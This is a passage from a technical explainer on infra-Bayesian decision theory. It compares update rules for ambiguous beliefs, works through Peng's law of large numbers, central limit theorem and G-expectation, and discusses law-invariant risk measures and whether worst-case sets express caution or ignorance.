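h′(f) = Σ ζᵢPᵢhᵢ′(f) / Σ ζᵢPᵢ.

The learner updates each hypothesis i separately and multiplies its prior probability by Pᵢ. If the hypotheses are ordinary distributions, Pᵢ is the probability of the evidence under hypothesis i, and the update is Bayes' rule.

For other hypotheses, Pᵢ depends on g. Suppose the player thinks the urn is equally likely to be Ellsberg's or one with 30 balls of each colour, and then hears "not yellow". For the urn with 30 of each, the probability of this evidence is 2/3 whatever g is. For Ellsberg's urn, P is the lowest possible probability of the evidence, 1/3, when g = 0, and the highest, 1, when g = 1.

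| Payoff g on yellow | Weight of Ellsberg's urn | Weight of the known urn | Bet on red | Bet on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |

The ticket therefore changes both the player's confidence in the hypotheses and their preference between colours. Kosoy and Appel say P is better read as a measure of how much is at stake on the event than as a probability.

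The update fails if P is 0. Suppose the ball is black. With g = 0, Ellsberg's urn has P = 0, because it might have held no black balls. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the known urn then gets all the weight, even though most compositions of Ellsberg's urn would have made black quite likely. With g = 1, Ellsberg's urn has P = 2/3 and keeps some of the weight.

The theorem also needs definite prior probabilities. If the learner takes a worst case over the weights ζᵢ as well, the terms hᵢ[0, g] affect which weights are worst. The terms then no longer cancel, so the learner can't update the hypotheses one at a time.

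### Who had the rule first?

The central idea of Kosoy and Appel's update rule was in print by 1993, although they counted the rule among their innovations. Pires summarises a paper on ambiguous beliefs in which Gilboa and Schmeidler fix an act that supplies the payoffs outside the observed event. Under their rule, a person prefers one payoff to another after the event if they preferred it beforehand, when both were completed by the fixed act. This gives the same ranking as h′, since subtracting h[0, g] and dividing by P don't change the order.

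Gilboa and Schmeidler recommended filling in the best possible prize. They considered this suitably pessimistic, because any evidence then leaves the person disappointed that the alternative didn't happen. They also proved that it amounts to maximum likelihood updating for preferences that fit both the maxmin model and Choquet expected utility. In the urn, the best prize is g = 1, and the resulting values, 1/3 and 2/3, match those from maximum likelihood.

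A rule that fills in the best prize regardless of what the person would have received isn't dynamically consistent, as the example of the player without a ticket showed. An earlier rule, from Mark Machina and Schmeidler in 1992, fills in the payoffs of the plan the person chose. In *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2008) write this rule for a general functional V as ranking payoffs by V[f, g], which is Kosoy and Appel's update before normalisation.

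Full Bayesian updating fits the same pattern, except that g depends on f. Pires's key axiom implies that the updated value of f is the number y for which h[f, y] = y. For the bet on red this is 1/3, because filling in 1/3 on yellow gives the combined payoff a worst-case value of 1/3. For the bet on black, the updated value is 0. The rule compares the two bets with different payoffs on yellow, which is why its ranking of them can differ from the ranking before the evidence.

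Economists had a reason not to adopt the Machina–Schmeidler rule in general, since they wanted closure, meaning that a preference of a given type keeps that type after the update. In Choquet expected utility, a person weights events with numbers that needn't add up like probabilities. According to Wang (2003), Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that updates stay within this model only if the filled-in payoff is the highest or the lowest possible. The urn's worst-case values have the Choquet form, but the argument against a set of distributions at g = 1/2 also rules out a Choquet representation there, with q as the weight of black. Hanany and Klibanoff add that the Machina–Schmeidler rule doesn't preserve variational preferences, the counterpart of cash-additive infradistributions.

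Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) kept closure and let the updated set of distributions depend on the problem. Their method first finds the distributions under which the planned bet is still the best one available after the evidence, and takes the lowest value that the bet has under any of them after conditioning. It then keeps every distribution under which the planned bet has at least that value after conditioning. A player without a ticket planned to bet on red, so the method keeps the distributions with p ≤ 1/3. The ticket holder planned to bet on black, so the method keeps those with p ≥ 1/3. The table shows the values of red and black, in that order, under each rule after "not yellow".

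| Rule | Yellow would have paid 0 | Yellow would have paid 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| Hanany and Klibanoff | 1/2, 0 | 1/3, 1/2 |
| Infra-Bayesian | 1, 0 | 1/3, 2/3 |

The last two rules both preserve both plans, but they differ when the player has more options. Suppose the player without a ticket could also take a hedge that pays 19/36 whether the ball is red or black. Before the draw, the hedge was worth less than the bet on red, so the plan is still to bet on red. But if the lowest conditional probability of red in the set were only 1/2, the player would now switch to the hedge. Hanany and Klibanoff's method therefore shrinks the set until every distribution in it gives red a conditional probability of at least 19/36. For the ticket holder, black needs the same minimum, and no distribution can give both colors at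 least 19/36.

An option that the player rejects can thus change the updated belief. Hanany and Klibanoff proved that any dynamically consistent rule that preserves the maxmin form must depend in some way on the available options. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) gives algorithms that make such updates practical. The infra-Bayesian update depends on g but not on the list of options, so the hedge does not change it.

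Kosoy and Appel added a class of beliefs that is closed under the older rule, and a way to carry out the update on the members of the set. Closure is easy to show for functionals, because if h is monotone and concave, fixing g leaves a functional of f that is also monotone and concave. The set form is more informative because it shows that a worst case over probability distributions becomes a worst case over measures with various masses and offsets, and it gives a simple formula for each. The theorem on mixtures connects the rule to Bayesian learning. Kosoy has since acknowledged that the correct rule appears in Gilboa and Schmeidler's paper, and now considers the main novelty to be combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning.

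### Payoffs that can no longer occur

A consequentialist will object that the ticket on yellow is worthless once the ball is known not to be yellow. Two people with the same prior information and the same evidence should then agree about red and black, whatever tickets they held on yellow. A belief that depends on such tickets also confuses what a person thinks with what they stood to gain. *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2018) avoids this with a rule whose conditional values depend only on payoffs within the observed event. Agents who follow the rule evaluate bets by backward induction, but they may care about when they learn things, even if the information can't affect any decision.

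The reply is that the choice between red and black depended on the payoff on yellow before any evidence arrived. A payment on yellow protects a bet on black, because an urn with few black balls has many yellow ones. This is why the typical player prefers black to red with the ticket and red to black without it. Anyone who considers those preferences reasonable has already accepted this dependence, and ignoring yellow later means overturning the original choice. If the dependence seems absurd, that is a reason to reject the original preferences too, and the maxmin rule for this urn along with them.

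Keeping track of ruled-out outcomes can also matter when a person's choice affects how likely they are to face it. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds a traveller stranded in a desert and offers a lift only after predicting that the traveller will pay on arrival. Suppose the prediction is right 99% of the time. Dying in the desert is worth 0, arriving and paying 0.4, and arriving without paying 0.5. A traveller who uses ordinary conditioning compares 0.4 with 0.5 on arrival and doesn't pay. An infra-Bayesian traveller keeps the mass of each policy's measure, 0.99 for paying and 0.01 for not paying, and rescales both by the same factor. With g = 0 for dying, this traveller compares 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 with 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 and pays, as planned.

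The reply is weaker when the agent doesn't know g. The ticket holder can read the payoff for yellow on the ticket, but an agent that would have faced more decisions after "yellow" has to work out what it would have done there. In general, it must find the best complete plan first, and updating then only confirms the part of the plan that applies. The updated set is still a convenient summary of what the agent needs to remember, and the agent can use it to rank options it hadn't considered the same way it would have ranked them in advance. Kosoy doubts that a good update rule is strictly necessary for infra-Bayesianism, and thinks good learning algorithms matter more in practice.

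## What do Peng's limit theorems and G-expectation add?

The founding infra-Bayesian posts build infinite products of infradistributions but contain no theorem about averages or sums over many stages. Peng proved a law of large numbers and a central limit theorem for such products, and extended the theory to paths in continuous time. The limits differ from the classical ones because an adversary can react to each outcome before the next one occurs.

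### Averages

Suppose a player draws from an endless row of Peng's boxes. In each box, between 40% and 50% of the balls aren't yellow. Peng's one-way independence allows the banker to fill a box after seeing the earlier draws. What share of the draws won't be yellow in the long run?

Let X₁, X₂, … be quantities with the same upper expectations, each independent from those before it. Let c₁ = −E[−X₁] be their lower mean, c₂ = E[X₁] their upper mean, and Aₙ the average of the first n. Peng proved that, for every continuous function φ that grows at most linearly,

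E[φ(Aₙ)] → the maximum of φ(c) over c₁ ≤ c ≤ c₂.

For the lower expectation, the limit is the minimum of φ over the same range. In the example, the banker can pick any share from 0.4 to 0.5 and use it for every box, and the average then converges to that share.

The average doesn't have to settle. If it is 0.4 after 100 draws, the banker can use 0.5 for the next 900 and bring it to 0.49. Using 0.4 for the next 9,000 brings it back to about 0.41, and the banker can keep alternating in longer and longer runs forever. *Limit theorems with rate of convergence under sublinear expectations* (Fang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) shows that when c₁ < c₂, there is no random variable that the averages approach in upper expected distance.

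They also bound how far the average can stray outside the range. If s² is the largest variance of one draw under any distribution in the set, then

E[(distance from Aₙ to the range)²] ≤ 2(s² + (c₂ − c₁)²)/n.

For the boxes, s² is 0.25, so the bound is 0.52/n. After 10,000 draws, the root-mean-square distance is at most 0.0072, whatever the banker does.

The bound has a short proof. Let d be the amount by which the running total exceeds c₂ times the number of draws so far, or 0 if it doesn't exceed it. After a new draw X, the square of this excess is at most

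d² + 2d(X − c₂) + (X − c₂)².

The upper mean of X is c₂, so the middle term has upper expectation 0 given the earlier draws. Each draw therefore adds at most s² + (c₂ − c₁)² to the upper expectation of the squared excess. Summing these contributions over n draws and dividing by n² gives half of the bound, and the same argument at the lower mean gives the other half.

Fang and colleagues extend the bound to several dimensions, where the possible means form a polytope. This lets us interpret the set of distributions for Ellsberg's urn in terms of frequencies. If a player draws once from each of many such urns, the frequencies of red, black and yellow form a point in the triangle of distributions. That point ends up near the segment that represents the urn's set of distributions, and it can be near any part of that segment.

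A strong law concerns the whole infinite sequence rather than the average at some large n. *Strong law of large numbers for φ-sub-Gaussian random variables under sub-linear expectation* (2026) gives the usual form, in which every cluster point of the averages lies between c₁ and c₂ with lower probability 1. For bounded draws, this follows from classical theory. Under every distribution in the set, the mean of each draw given the past lies between c₁ and c₂, and the average difference between the draws and these conditional means converges to 0 with probability 1.

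Recent work weakens the conditions for the law of large numbers. Kozlov's *On the Strong Law of Large Numbers under Sublinear Expectations* (2026) assumes less integrability than an earlier version by Cheng Hu, and *The law of large numbers for non-additive capacities without continuity* (2026) drops the assumption that upper probabilities are continuous.

### Fluctuations around a known mean

Scored as before (1 for white, −1 for black, 0 for yellow), each ball has mean 0 and a variance between 0.4 and 0.5. The average then converges to 0. To see the fluctuations, divide the sum by √n instead of n:

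Sₙ = (X₁ + … + Xₙ)/√n.

In the classical central limit theorem, the variance is a known number σ², and the expectation of φ(Sₙ) tends to the expectation of φ under a normal distribution. One can compute this limit from the heat equation,

∂u/∂t = ½σ² ∂²u/∂x², with u(0, x) = φ(x),

which describes how an initial temperature profile φ spreads out over time. The limit is u(1, 0).

Peng's theorem replaces the heat equation with

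∂u/∂t = G(∂²u/∂x²), where G(a) = ½E[aX₁²].

If the variance lies between σ₁² and σ₂², G(a) is ½σ₂²a for positive a and ½σ₁²a for negative a. For the boxes, these values are 0.25a and 0.2a. As before, E[φ(Sₙ)] tends to u(1, 0). Peng calls the limiting distribution G-normal.

Here u(t, x) is the upper expectation of the final payoff when the scaled sum is at x and a fraction t of the draws remains. G encodes the adversary's choice of variance at each point. The adversary uses the larger variance where u curves upward in x, because more spread raises the expected payoff there, and the smaller one where u curves downward.

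The proof follows u through the draws one at a time. A draw X moves the scaled sum by X/√n and uses up 1/n of the time. By Taylor's formula, this changes u by approximately

−(1/n) ∂u/∂t + (X/√n) ∂u/∂x + (X²/2n) ∂²u/∂x².

When we take the upper expectation, the middle term drops out because X has mean 0 under every distribution in the set. The last term contributes G(∂²u/∂x²)/n, which cancels the first term because u solves the equation. The upper expectation of u therefore stays almost constant from the start, where it is u(1, 0), to the end, where it is E[φ(Sₙ)].

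The total approximation error over n steps must also go to zero as n grows, which requires u to be smooth enough. Peng gets this smoothness from a theorem by Nikolai Krylov on equations of this type, but the theorem requires the lower variance to be positive. If the lower variance is 0, Peng adds a little normal noise to every draw and then lets the noise shrink to zero.

The proof uses only the means and variances of the draws. Two kinds of box whose draws have mean 0 and the same range of variances therefore have the same limit, even if their sets of distributions otherwise differ.

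### A probability of 0.528

For a convex φ, the solution u stays convex, so the adversary always uses the larger variance. The limit is then the expectation under an ordinary normal distribution, with variance 0.5 for the boxes. For a concave φ, the variance is 0.4. For example, the upper expectation of |Sₙ| tends to 0.564 and its lower expectation tends to 0.505.

Peng thinks this helps explain why traders and risk managers can often use normal distributions without careful data analysis. A normal distribution with a suitable variance gives the right answer for many typical payoffs, but Peng warns that such calculations are risky for people who don't understand why they work.

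A bet that Sₙ will be at most 0 is neither convex nor concave. Each normal distribution with mean 0 gives this event probability 1/2, but its upper probability tends to about 0.528 because the banker can change the variance along the way. The banker uses the larger variance while the sum is positive, to improve its chance of falling back to 0, and the smaller variance once it is negative, to help keep it negative.

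Peng, Yang and Yao (2018), in *Improving Value-at-Risk prediction under model uncertainty*, give a closed formula for the upper probability that a G-normal quantity is at most x. It is the area to the left of x under a curve made of two half-bells. The left half has the width of a normal curve with standard deviation σ₂, the right half has the width of one with σ₁, and they meet at the same height at 0. The area of each half is proportional to its width, so the area to the left of 0 is

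σ₂/(σ₁ + σ₂) = 0.7071/(0.6325 + 0.7071) ≈ 0.528.

This curve comes from a solution of Peng's equation. On each side of 0, the solution satisfies an ordinary heat equation with that side's variance, and its values and slopes match at 0.

| x | Highest probability of at most x with one fixed variance | Upper probability under the G-normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.528 |
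| 1 | 0.943 | 0.946 |

The G-normal distribution is therefore more than a normal distribution with an unknown variance. Peng also notes that the cube of a G-normal variable has a positive upper expectation, while the cube of any normal variable with mean 0 has expectation 0.

The limits depend on how much the banker can react.

| What the banker can do | Long-run share of balls that aren't yellow | Highest limiting probability that Sₙ ≤ 0 |
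|---|---|---|
| Choose one composition for all boxes | Settles at a value from 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fill all boxes in advance | Stays in that range but may not settle | 0.5 |
| Fill each box after seeing earlier draws | Stays in that range but may not settle | 0.528 |
| Correlate the draws freely | Can be anything from 0 to 1 | 1 |

A banker who can correlate the draws freely can make all of them yellow or none of them, so no law of large numbers holds. The banker can also pair each ball with one of opposite value, which keeps the sum at 0.

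The same calculation solves a problem with no adversary, the two-armed bandit, in which a gambler chooses between two slot machines before each round. Both machines have mean 0, but one has variance 0.4 and the other 0.5, and the gambler wins a prize for not being behind at the end. The best strategy is to play the more variable machine when behind and the steadier one when ahead. Over many rounds, this strategy wins the prize about 52.8% of the time, while neither machine alone does better than 50% in the limit. Here the upper expectation measures the best the gambler can achieve.

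### Uncertain drift and uncertain volatility

In continuous time, Brownian motion replaces the sum. It is a random continuous path whose increments are independent and normally distributed, with variance equal to the elapsed time. Peng developed one theory for uncertainty about its drift (its average direction of movement) and another for uncertainty about its volatility (the size of its fluctuations).

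Peng introduced the g-expectation, which deals with drift, in 1997. It values a payoff f at time T by working backwards through a backward stochastic differential equation,

dy = −g(z) dt + z dB, with y = f at time T.

B is an ordinary Brownian motion, y is the current value of the payoff, and z is how strongly that value responds to the next movement of B. The g-expectation of f is y at time 0, which equals the ordinary expectation when g = 0.

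With g(z) = κ|z|, the g-expectation is the upper expectation over all models in which B has a drift between −κ and κ that may depend on the path so far. If f is the position of the path at time T, then z = 1 and the value at time t is B_t + κ(T − t), so the value at time 0 is κT, which is the mean of f when the drift is always κ.

Other choices of g introduce penalties. For a bounded payoff f, g(z) = z²/2 gives the logarithm of the ordinary expectation of e^f, the upper form of the entropic risk measure. Zengjing Chen and Larry Epstein used g-expectations in 2002 to model investors. Peng and colleagues describe this model as adding a premium for ambiguity to the usual premium for risk.

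A bounded change of drift over a finite time doesn't affect which events have probability 0. The models with drifts between −κ and κ therefore all share ordinary Brownian motion as a reference measure.

G-expectation, with a capital G, lets the volatility vary between σ₁ and σ₂. As a set of distributions, it contains the laws of all paths built from an ordinary Brownian motion W by

dB = θ dW,

where θ stays between σ₁ and σ₂ and may depend on the past. Song (2010), in *Some properties on G-evaluation and its applications to G-martingale decomposition*, points out that B is a martingale under every distribution in the closure of this set, so its expected future position is always its current one. The increments of B are G-normal under the upper expectation.

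These distributions have no common reference measure, as explained earlier. An observer can calculate the volatility from the path by adding up the squares of many tiny increments. The limit of this sum is the path's quadratic variation, which up to time t can be anything from σ₁²t to σ₂²t and has a maximal distribution. The law of large numbers explains this, because the sum has many small terms whose means are uncertain.

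The quadratic variation also measures how much a hedge overshoots. Suppose a seller owes the square of B at time 1 and holds σ₂² in cash, its upper expectation. If the seller trades in B and always holds 2B units, the final wealth is

B² + (σ₂² − quadratic variation).

The term in brackets can't be negative, so the seller can always pay and keeps the difference if volatility was lower than the worst case. Song proved that such a decomposition exists for every payoff in the theory's completed space that has a finite upper moment of some order above 1.

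G-expectation is continuous from above on bounded continuous payoffs of the path, so by the correspondence established earlier, it is the upper form of a crisp infradistribution over paths. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can therefore describe a process with unknown, changing volatility.

### Convergence rates

In the classical central limit theorem, the error is of order 1/√n for payoffs with bounded slope and draws with a finite third moment. *Normal Approximation by Stein's Method under Sublinear Expectations* (Song, 2017) gave the first rate for Peng's theorem, with an unspecified exponent. Fang and colleagues then got close to the classical rate for convex and concave payoffs. Krylov proved a slower rate that holds even when the lower variance is 0. *A Berry–Esseen Bound of Order (1+log n)/√n for Peng's Central Limit Theorem* (Song, 2026) gave nearly the classical rate for all bounded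 payoffs with bounded slope.

| Result | Payoffs with bounded slope | Lower variance | Order of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song, 2017 | Bounded | Positive | n^(−α/2) for some α between 0 and 1 |
| Fang and colleagues | Convex or concave | Positive for concave payoffs | (1 + log n)/√n |
| Krylov | General | May be 0 | n^(−1/6) |
| Song, 2026 | Bounded | Positive | (1 + log n)/√n |

The logarithm in the 2026 bound comes from the smoothness of u. With time t remaining, the second derivative of u can change with x at a rate of up to a constant times 1/t. Each draw adds an error proportional to this rate, and adding up 1/t over all but the last of the n draws gives log n. Song bounds the error from the last draw separately.

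For the boxes and a payoff with slope at most 1, Song's bound is about (3.98 log n + 1.41)/√n, which is 0.38 after 10,000 draws and 0.056 after a million. The upper and lower limits for the absolute value of Sₙ differ by only 0.06, so the bound can't separate them until the number of draws is very large. The theorem also doesn't cover bets that pay 1 or 0, such as the bet that Sₙ ≤ 0, because their payoffs jump.

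If the mean is uncertain too, the sum divided by √n can diverge to infinity. Fang and colleagues therefore subtract either the lower or the upper mean from each draw and divide by a suitable standard deviation. Both choices depend on the payoff and the earlier draws. The adjusted sum then tends to an ordinary normal distribution, with an error of order (log n)/√n.

### Estimating the range from data

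The overall average of the data can't estimate both the lower and the upper mean. Hanqing Jin and Peng proposed dividing the data into k blocks of n observations and averaging each block. The largest block average estimates the upper mean, and the smallest estimates the lower mean.

Fang and colleagues proved that the expected squared amount by which the estimate exceeds the upper mean is at most a constant times k/n. For 10 blocks of 10,000 draws from the boxes, the argument above gives a root-mean-square excess of at most 0.016. Using more blocks makes a temporary change in the boxes easier to detect, but each block is then shorter and its average noisier.

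The guarantee works in one direction only. If the banker could use a share of 0.5 but never does, no estimator can discover that 0.5 was possible. The data show only the part of the range the banker has used, so a cautious player may want to allow for shares outside it.

Peng and colleagues applied the method to Value at Risk. They estimated the range of volatility from the largest and smallest variances in moving windows of past returns, and used that range in the formula for the G-normal distribution. If volatility lies between 0.5 and 1, the 1% Value at Risk is 2.43, compared with 2.33 for a normal distribution with volatility 1. The extra 0.10 allows for volatility changing at the worst times.

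They tested the method on the NASDAQ Composite from 1971 to 2001 and the S&P 500 from 2000 to 2018. A good forecast at the 1% level should be too low on 1% of days. Their method came closer to such targets than three standard models in almost every comparison. But they chose the window length so that the long-run failure rate on the same series matched the target, which gave the method an advantage. For the Chinese CSI 300 index, they found no window length that worked.

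### Which infradistributions obey these laws?

For crisp infradistributions with bounded outcomes, Peng's theorems apply after a change of sign. Kosoy and Appel's direct product is Peng's one-way independence, so repeating it gives exactly the sequences the theorems cover. The central limit theorem also requires a known mean. The strong law concerns the distributions in the set, because the event that the averages stay in the range doesn't have a continuous payoff.

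When outcomes are unbounded, the limit theorems need a moment condition, which compactness of the set of distributions doesn't guarantee. In the earlier example, Pₙ gives the number n probability 1/n and the number 1 the rest, so the means all lie between 1 and 2. For a large number N of draws, the adversary can use P_N every time. The number N then comes up at least twice with probability about 0.26, and when it does, the average is about 3 or more. So the average can be well outside the range of means however many draws there are.

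Peng rules this out by requiring a finite upper moment of some order above 1 for the law of large numbers, and above 2 for the central limit theorem. According to *The convergence of the sums of independent random variables* (2019), Zhang weakened the second requirement to the condition that E[max(X² − c, 0)] tends to 0 as c grows.

Cash-additive infradistributions that aren't crisp have penalties, and the result depends on the size of the payoff. An example is repeated draws from fresh copies of the modified urn, in which the distribution with p = 1/3 has penalty 0 and the one with p = 0 has penalty 0.1. The result for a payoff equal to the share of black balls differs from the result for one equal to their number.

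| Draws | Value of the share of black balls | Value of the number of black balls, per draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 or more | 1/3 | 0.1 |

The adversary incurs a penalty at each draw where it uses p = 0. When the payoff is a share, each draw changes it little, and after a few draws the penalty outweighs the gain from using p = 0. Only the distribution with penalty 0 then matters. When the payoff grows with the number of draws, the gain continues to outweigh the penalty.

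Blessing and Kupper (2022), in *Nonlinear semigroups and limit theorems for convex expectations*, proved limit theorems for payoffs of this growing kind. For the average Aₙ and a bounded continuous f, their law of large numbers in terms of h is

h(n f(Aₙ))/n → the minimum over c of [f(c) + penalty(c)],

where penalty(c) is the smallest penalty of any distribution with mean c. For the entropic risk measure, this is Cramér's theorem, a classical result on how quickly large deviations of an average become improbable. Their central limit theorem again uses an equation with G(a) = E[½aX²], but G is now a general convex function.

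*Convergence rates for Chernoff-type approximations of convex monotone semigroups* (2023) gives a convergence rate for the central limit theorem if E[c|X|³] is finite for every c ≥ 0. Under a sublinear expectation, this only requires a finite third moment, but for the entropic measure, the exponential of c|X|³ must have a finite expectation.

Without cash-additivity, the theorems fail even for constant payoffs because, as shown earlier, each added stage can change a constant's value. With n copies of the Ellsberg urn updated on "not yellow" with g = 0, a sure loss of 1 has the value −3ⁿ. So a learner can't in general update its belief about one stage and then apply a limit theorem to repeated copies of the updated belief.

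The learner can instead update a crisp belief about the whole sequence. Suppose the evidence concerns only the first draw and has a positive lower probability P. If g = 0 and φ is nonnegative, the numerator in the update formula tends to P times the minimum of φ between c₁ and c₂. Dividing by P leaves that minimum, so the update doesn't change the limit in the law of large numbers.

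## Does a worst-case set express aversion to risk or ignorance of the odds?

A lower expectation can come from caution or from ignorance. A bank that knows the odds may still give its worst outcomes extra weight, while a learner may not know the odds. Both can arrive at the same set of distributions, and then they value every payoff identically.

### Three ways to get the same set

Three people value bets on a coin. For each probability of heads they think possible, they calculate the average payoff over the worst share λ of cases, which is expected shortfall with the sign changed. They value the bet at the lowest of these averages.

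| What the person knows about the probability of heads | Share λ | Range of probabilities in the worst-case set |
|---|---|---|
| It is 0.5 | 5/6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| It is between 0.45 and 0.55 | 11/12 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| It is between 0.4 and 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

For the person who knows the coin is fair, λ = 5/6 lets the weight on either side rise to 0.5 × 6/5 = 0.6. For the person with the range 0.45 to 0.55, it can rise to 0.55 × 12/11, which is also 0.6. All three people therefore value a bet on heads at 0.4 and agree on the value of every other payoff, so an observer can't tell from these values alone how much of the set comes from caution and how much from ignorance.

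Fröhlich and Williamson (2022), in *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities*, call the ambiguity "hallucinated" when a decision maker has a single distribution but acts as if others were possible. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2023) separate caution from ignorance by defining risk measures with two inputs, the loss and a set of plausible probabilities.

The three people do respond differently if they are all told that the coin is fair. The one who already knew keeps the value 0.4, the one with the narrower range moves to about 0.455, and the one who used ordinary expectations moves to 0.5.

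Aversion to risk and ignorance of the odds may also give different values over many flips. For the share of heads in 100 flips of a fair coin, the average over the worst 5/6 of cases is about 0.485, because the share rarely strays far from 1/2. If the probability of heads could be as low as 0.4 on every flip, the lower expectation of the share is still 0.4. But this difference isn't a reliable test either, because a regulator who knows the coin is fair also gets 0.4 by applying expected shortfall afresh at every flip, to be time-consistent.

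### Law-invariant risk measures

A risk measure is law-invariant if it gives the same value to any two payoffs with the same distribution, or "law", under the reference measure. Such a risk measure suits someone who knows the odds and cares only about how likely each amount is, not about which outcome produces it. Expected shortfall and the entropic measure are law-invariant.

Shigeo Kusuoka proved in 2001 that all coherent measures of this kind can be built from expected shortfalls. The notation h_λ(f) stands for the average of f over the worst share λ of cases, and h₀(f) for the lowest value of f, ignoring events of probability 0. The version of the theorem given by Delbaen and colleagues applies when the reference measure has no atoms.

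By Kusuoka's theorem, the lower expectation h(f) of a law-invariant coherent risk measure is the infimum of the average of h_λ(f) as the probability distribution of λ ranges over some set.

For convex risk measures, each distribution for λ also has a penalty.

Four equally likely outcomes, with payoffs −100, 0, 20 and 40, are enough to illustrate the proof. Suppose the set contains the distribution with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Swapping payoffs between outcomes doesn't change the value of a law-invariant measure, so the largest representing set must also contain every rearrangement of these four numbers. The worst rearrangement puts the largest probability on the lowest payoff, the next largest on the next lowest, and so on. It gives

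0.4(−100) + 0.3(0) + 0.2(20) + 0.1(40) = −32.

Any probabilities that decrease in this way are a mixture of the worst-case distributions for expected shortfall. Here the weights are 0.1 on level 1/4, 0.2 on level 1/2, 0.3 on level 3/4 and 0.4 on level 1. The same mixture of values is

0.1(−100) + 0.2(−50) + 0.3(−26.7) + 0.4(−10) = −32.

Doing this for every distribution in the set and taking the lowest result gives Kusuoka's formula. The average of all the rearrangements is the reference measure, which therefore always belongs to the set. So a law-invariant coherent measure never values a payoff above its ordinary expectation.

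If one mixture is enough for all payoffs, the measure is called spectral. Fröhlich and Williamson interpret its weights as a profile of risk aversion and point out that economists reinvented the same class as rank-dependent expected utility. In general, several sets of mixtures can represent the same measure, a problem that *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations* (2012) examines.

The theorem can fail when the reference probability has atoms. Take two outcomes with reference probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. Two payoffs have the same distribution only if they are identical, so every functional is law-invariant, including the one that returns the payoff on the second outcome. Under that functional, the value of a bet that pays 1 on the second outcome and 0 otherwise is 1, but under any mixture of expected shortfalls the value is at most 2/3.

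Any law-invariant set could describe ignorance of the odds, but some sets can't come from caution about known odds. Suppose a law-invariant risk measure on a space without atoms produced the typical choices in Ellsberg's urn. If one event is more probable than another, it contains an event exactly as probable as the other, so by monotonicity a bet on it is worth at least as much. The two choices would then require red to be both more and less probable than black, so caution about known odds can't explain them, and neither can a single distribution.

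### Does the set have to reflect reality?

Infra-Bayesianism treats a crisp set as a claim about the world, namely that the true distribution lies inside it.

In an online discussion, however, Kosoy remarked that infradistributions are just concave functionals, which seem a fairly general way to add risk aversion to decision theory. This puzzled another participant, who thought that a belief ought to reflect reality and that a set chosen to match someone's aversion to risk might not. The participant gave the example of a sequence of bits in which a fair coin determines the even bits and another agent chooses the odd ones. If you suspect that this agent slightly favours 1, risk aversion might lead you to make a small bet on 1, but you wouldn't bet at all if you treated the agent's choice as unknowable.

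Kosoy answered that with linear utility and a crisp belief, the best response to a single bet is to stake either as much as possible or nothing. The claim is easy to check. Let the person have a sure amount w and stake x at even odds on the next bit being 1, and let g be 1 if they win and −1 if they lose. A crisp h is cash-additive and positively homogeneous, so

h(w + xg) = w + x·h(g).

This is a straight line in x. If the lowest probability of a 1 is 0.55, then h(g) = 0.1 and the person should stake everything. If it is 0.45, then h(g) = −0.1 and they should stake nothing. A partial stake can be best only when h(g) = 0, and then every stake is equally good.

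The claim depends on starting from a sure amount. Suppose someone has a ticket that pays 1 if a ball from Ellsberg's urn is yellow, and can buy bets on black for 1/3 each. With x bets, the expected payoff is

2/3 − x/3 + p(x − 1),

where p is again the probability of black. Up to x = 1 the worst case is p = 2/3, and the value is x/3. Beyond that the worst case is p = 0, and the value is 2/3 − x/3. The person should buy exactly one bet, however many are on offer, because one bet on black hedges the ticket completely. Without the ticket, they should buy none.

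With an entropic penalty, a partial stake can be best even for someone who starts with a sure amount. Let the reference measure give a 1 probability 0.6. The stake x then adds

−ln(0.6e^(−x) + 0.4e^x)

to the value, which is largest at x = ½ ln 1.5 ≈ 0.203. The table compares this with the two crisp beliefs.

| Stake x | Gain in value, crisp with lowest probability 0.55 | Gain in value, crisp with lowest probability 0.45 | Gain in value, entropic |
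|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | −0.010 | 0.015 |
| 0.2 | 0.020 | −0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.4 | 0.040 | −0.040 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.100 | −0.100 | −0.269 |

At the best stake, the adversary chooses the distribution that makes the bit fair. The bet then has expected payoff 0, so the whole gain of 0.020 is the penalty for moving the probability from 0.6 to 0.5.

Kosoy gave a different non-crisp example, with a measure of mass 3 on outcome 0, a measure of mass 1 on outcome 1, and no offsets. If someone has 1/2 and stakes x on outcome 1, the worst-case value is the smaller of 3(1/2 − x) and 1/2 + x. The best stake is 1/4, which gives a value of 3/4. This belief is homogeneous but not cash-additive, so the best stake is always half of the person's wealth. With the entropic penalty, the best stake is 0.203 for anyone who has at least that much.

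The size of the stake therefore isn't enough to tell whether a person is cautious or ignorant of the odds. Someone who knows that a 1 has probability 0.6 and uses expected shortfall at level 5/6 stakes everything, because the lowest probability of a 1 in the set is 0.52. Someone who knows the same odds and has exponential utility makes the same partial bet as the entropic agent, because the two rank all payoffs alike.

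The other participant still wondered whether Kosoy was choosing a-measures to rationalise behaviour, when the facts ought to determine them. Kosoy replied with the fuzzy-set interpretation described earlier. This gives non-crisp beliefs a meaning, but it also makes some of them impossible to refute, though they can still turn out to be unhelpful. A crisp set is wrong if the true distribution lies outside it. The entropic belief about the bit gives every distribution a finite penalty, so it excludes none of them and only guarantees less under some than under others.

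Another reply in the discussion was that duality lets us interpret all risk aversion as radical uncertainty about part of the environment. A learner can give prior weight both to the hypothesis that the odd bits are unpredictable and to the hypothesis that they favour 1. It would bet on them occasionally and stop if it kept losing.

### Frequencies that never settle

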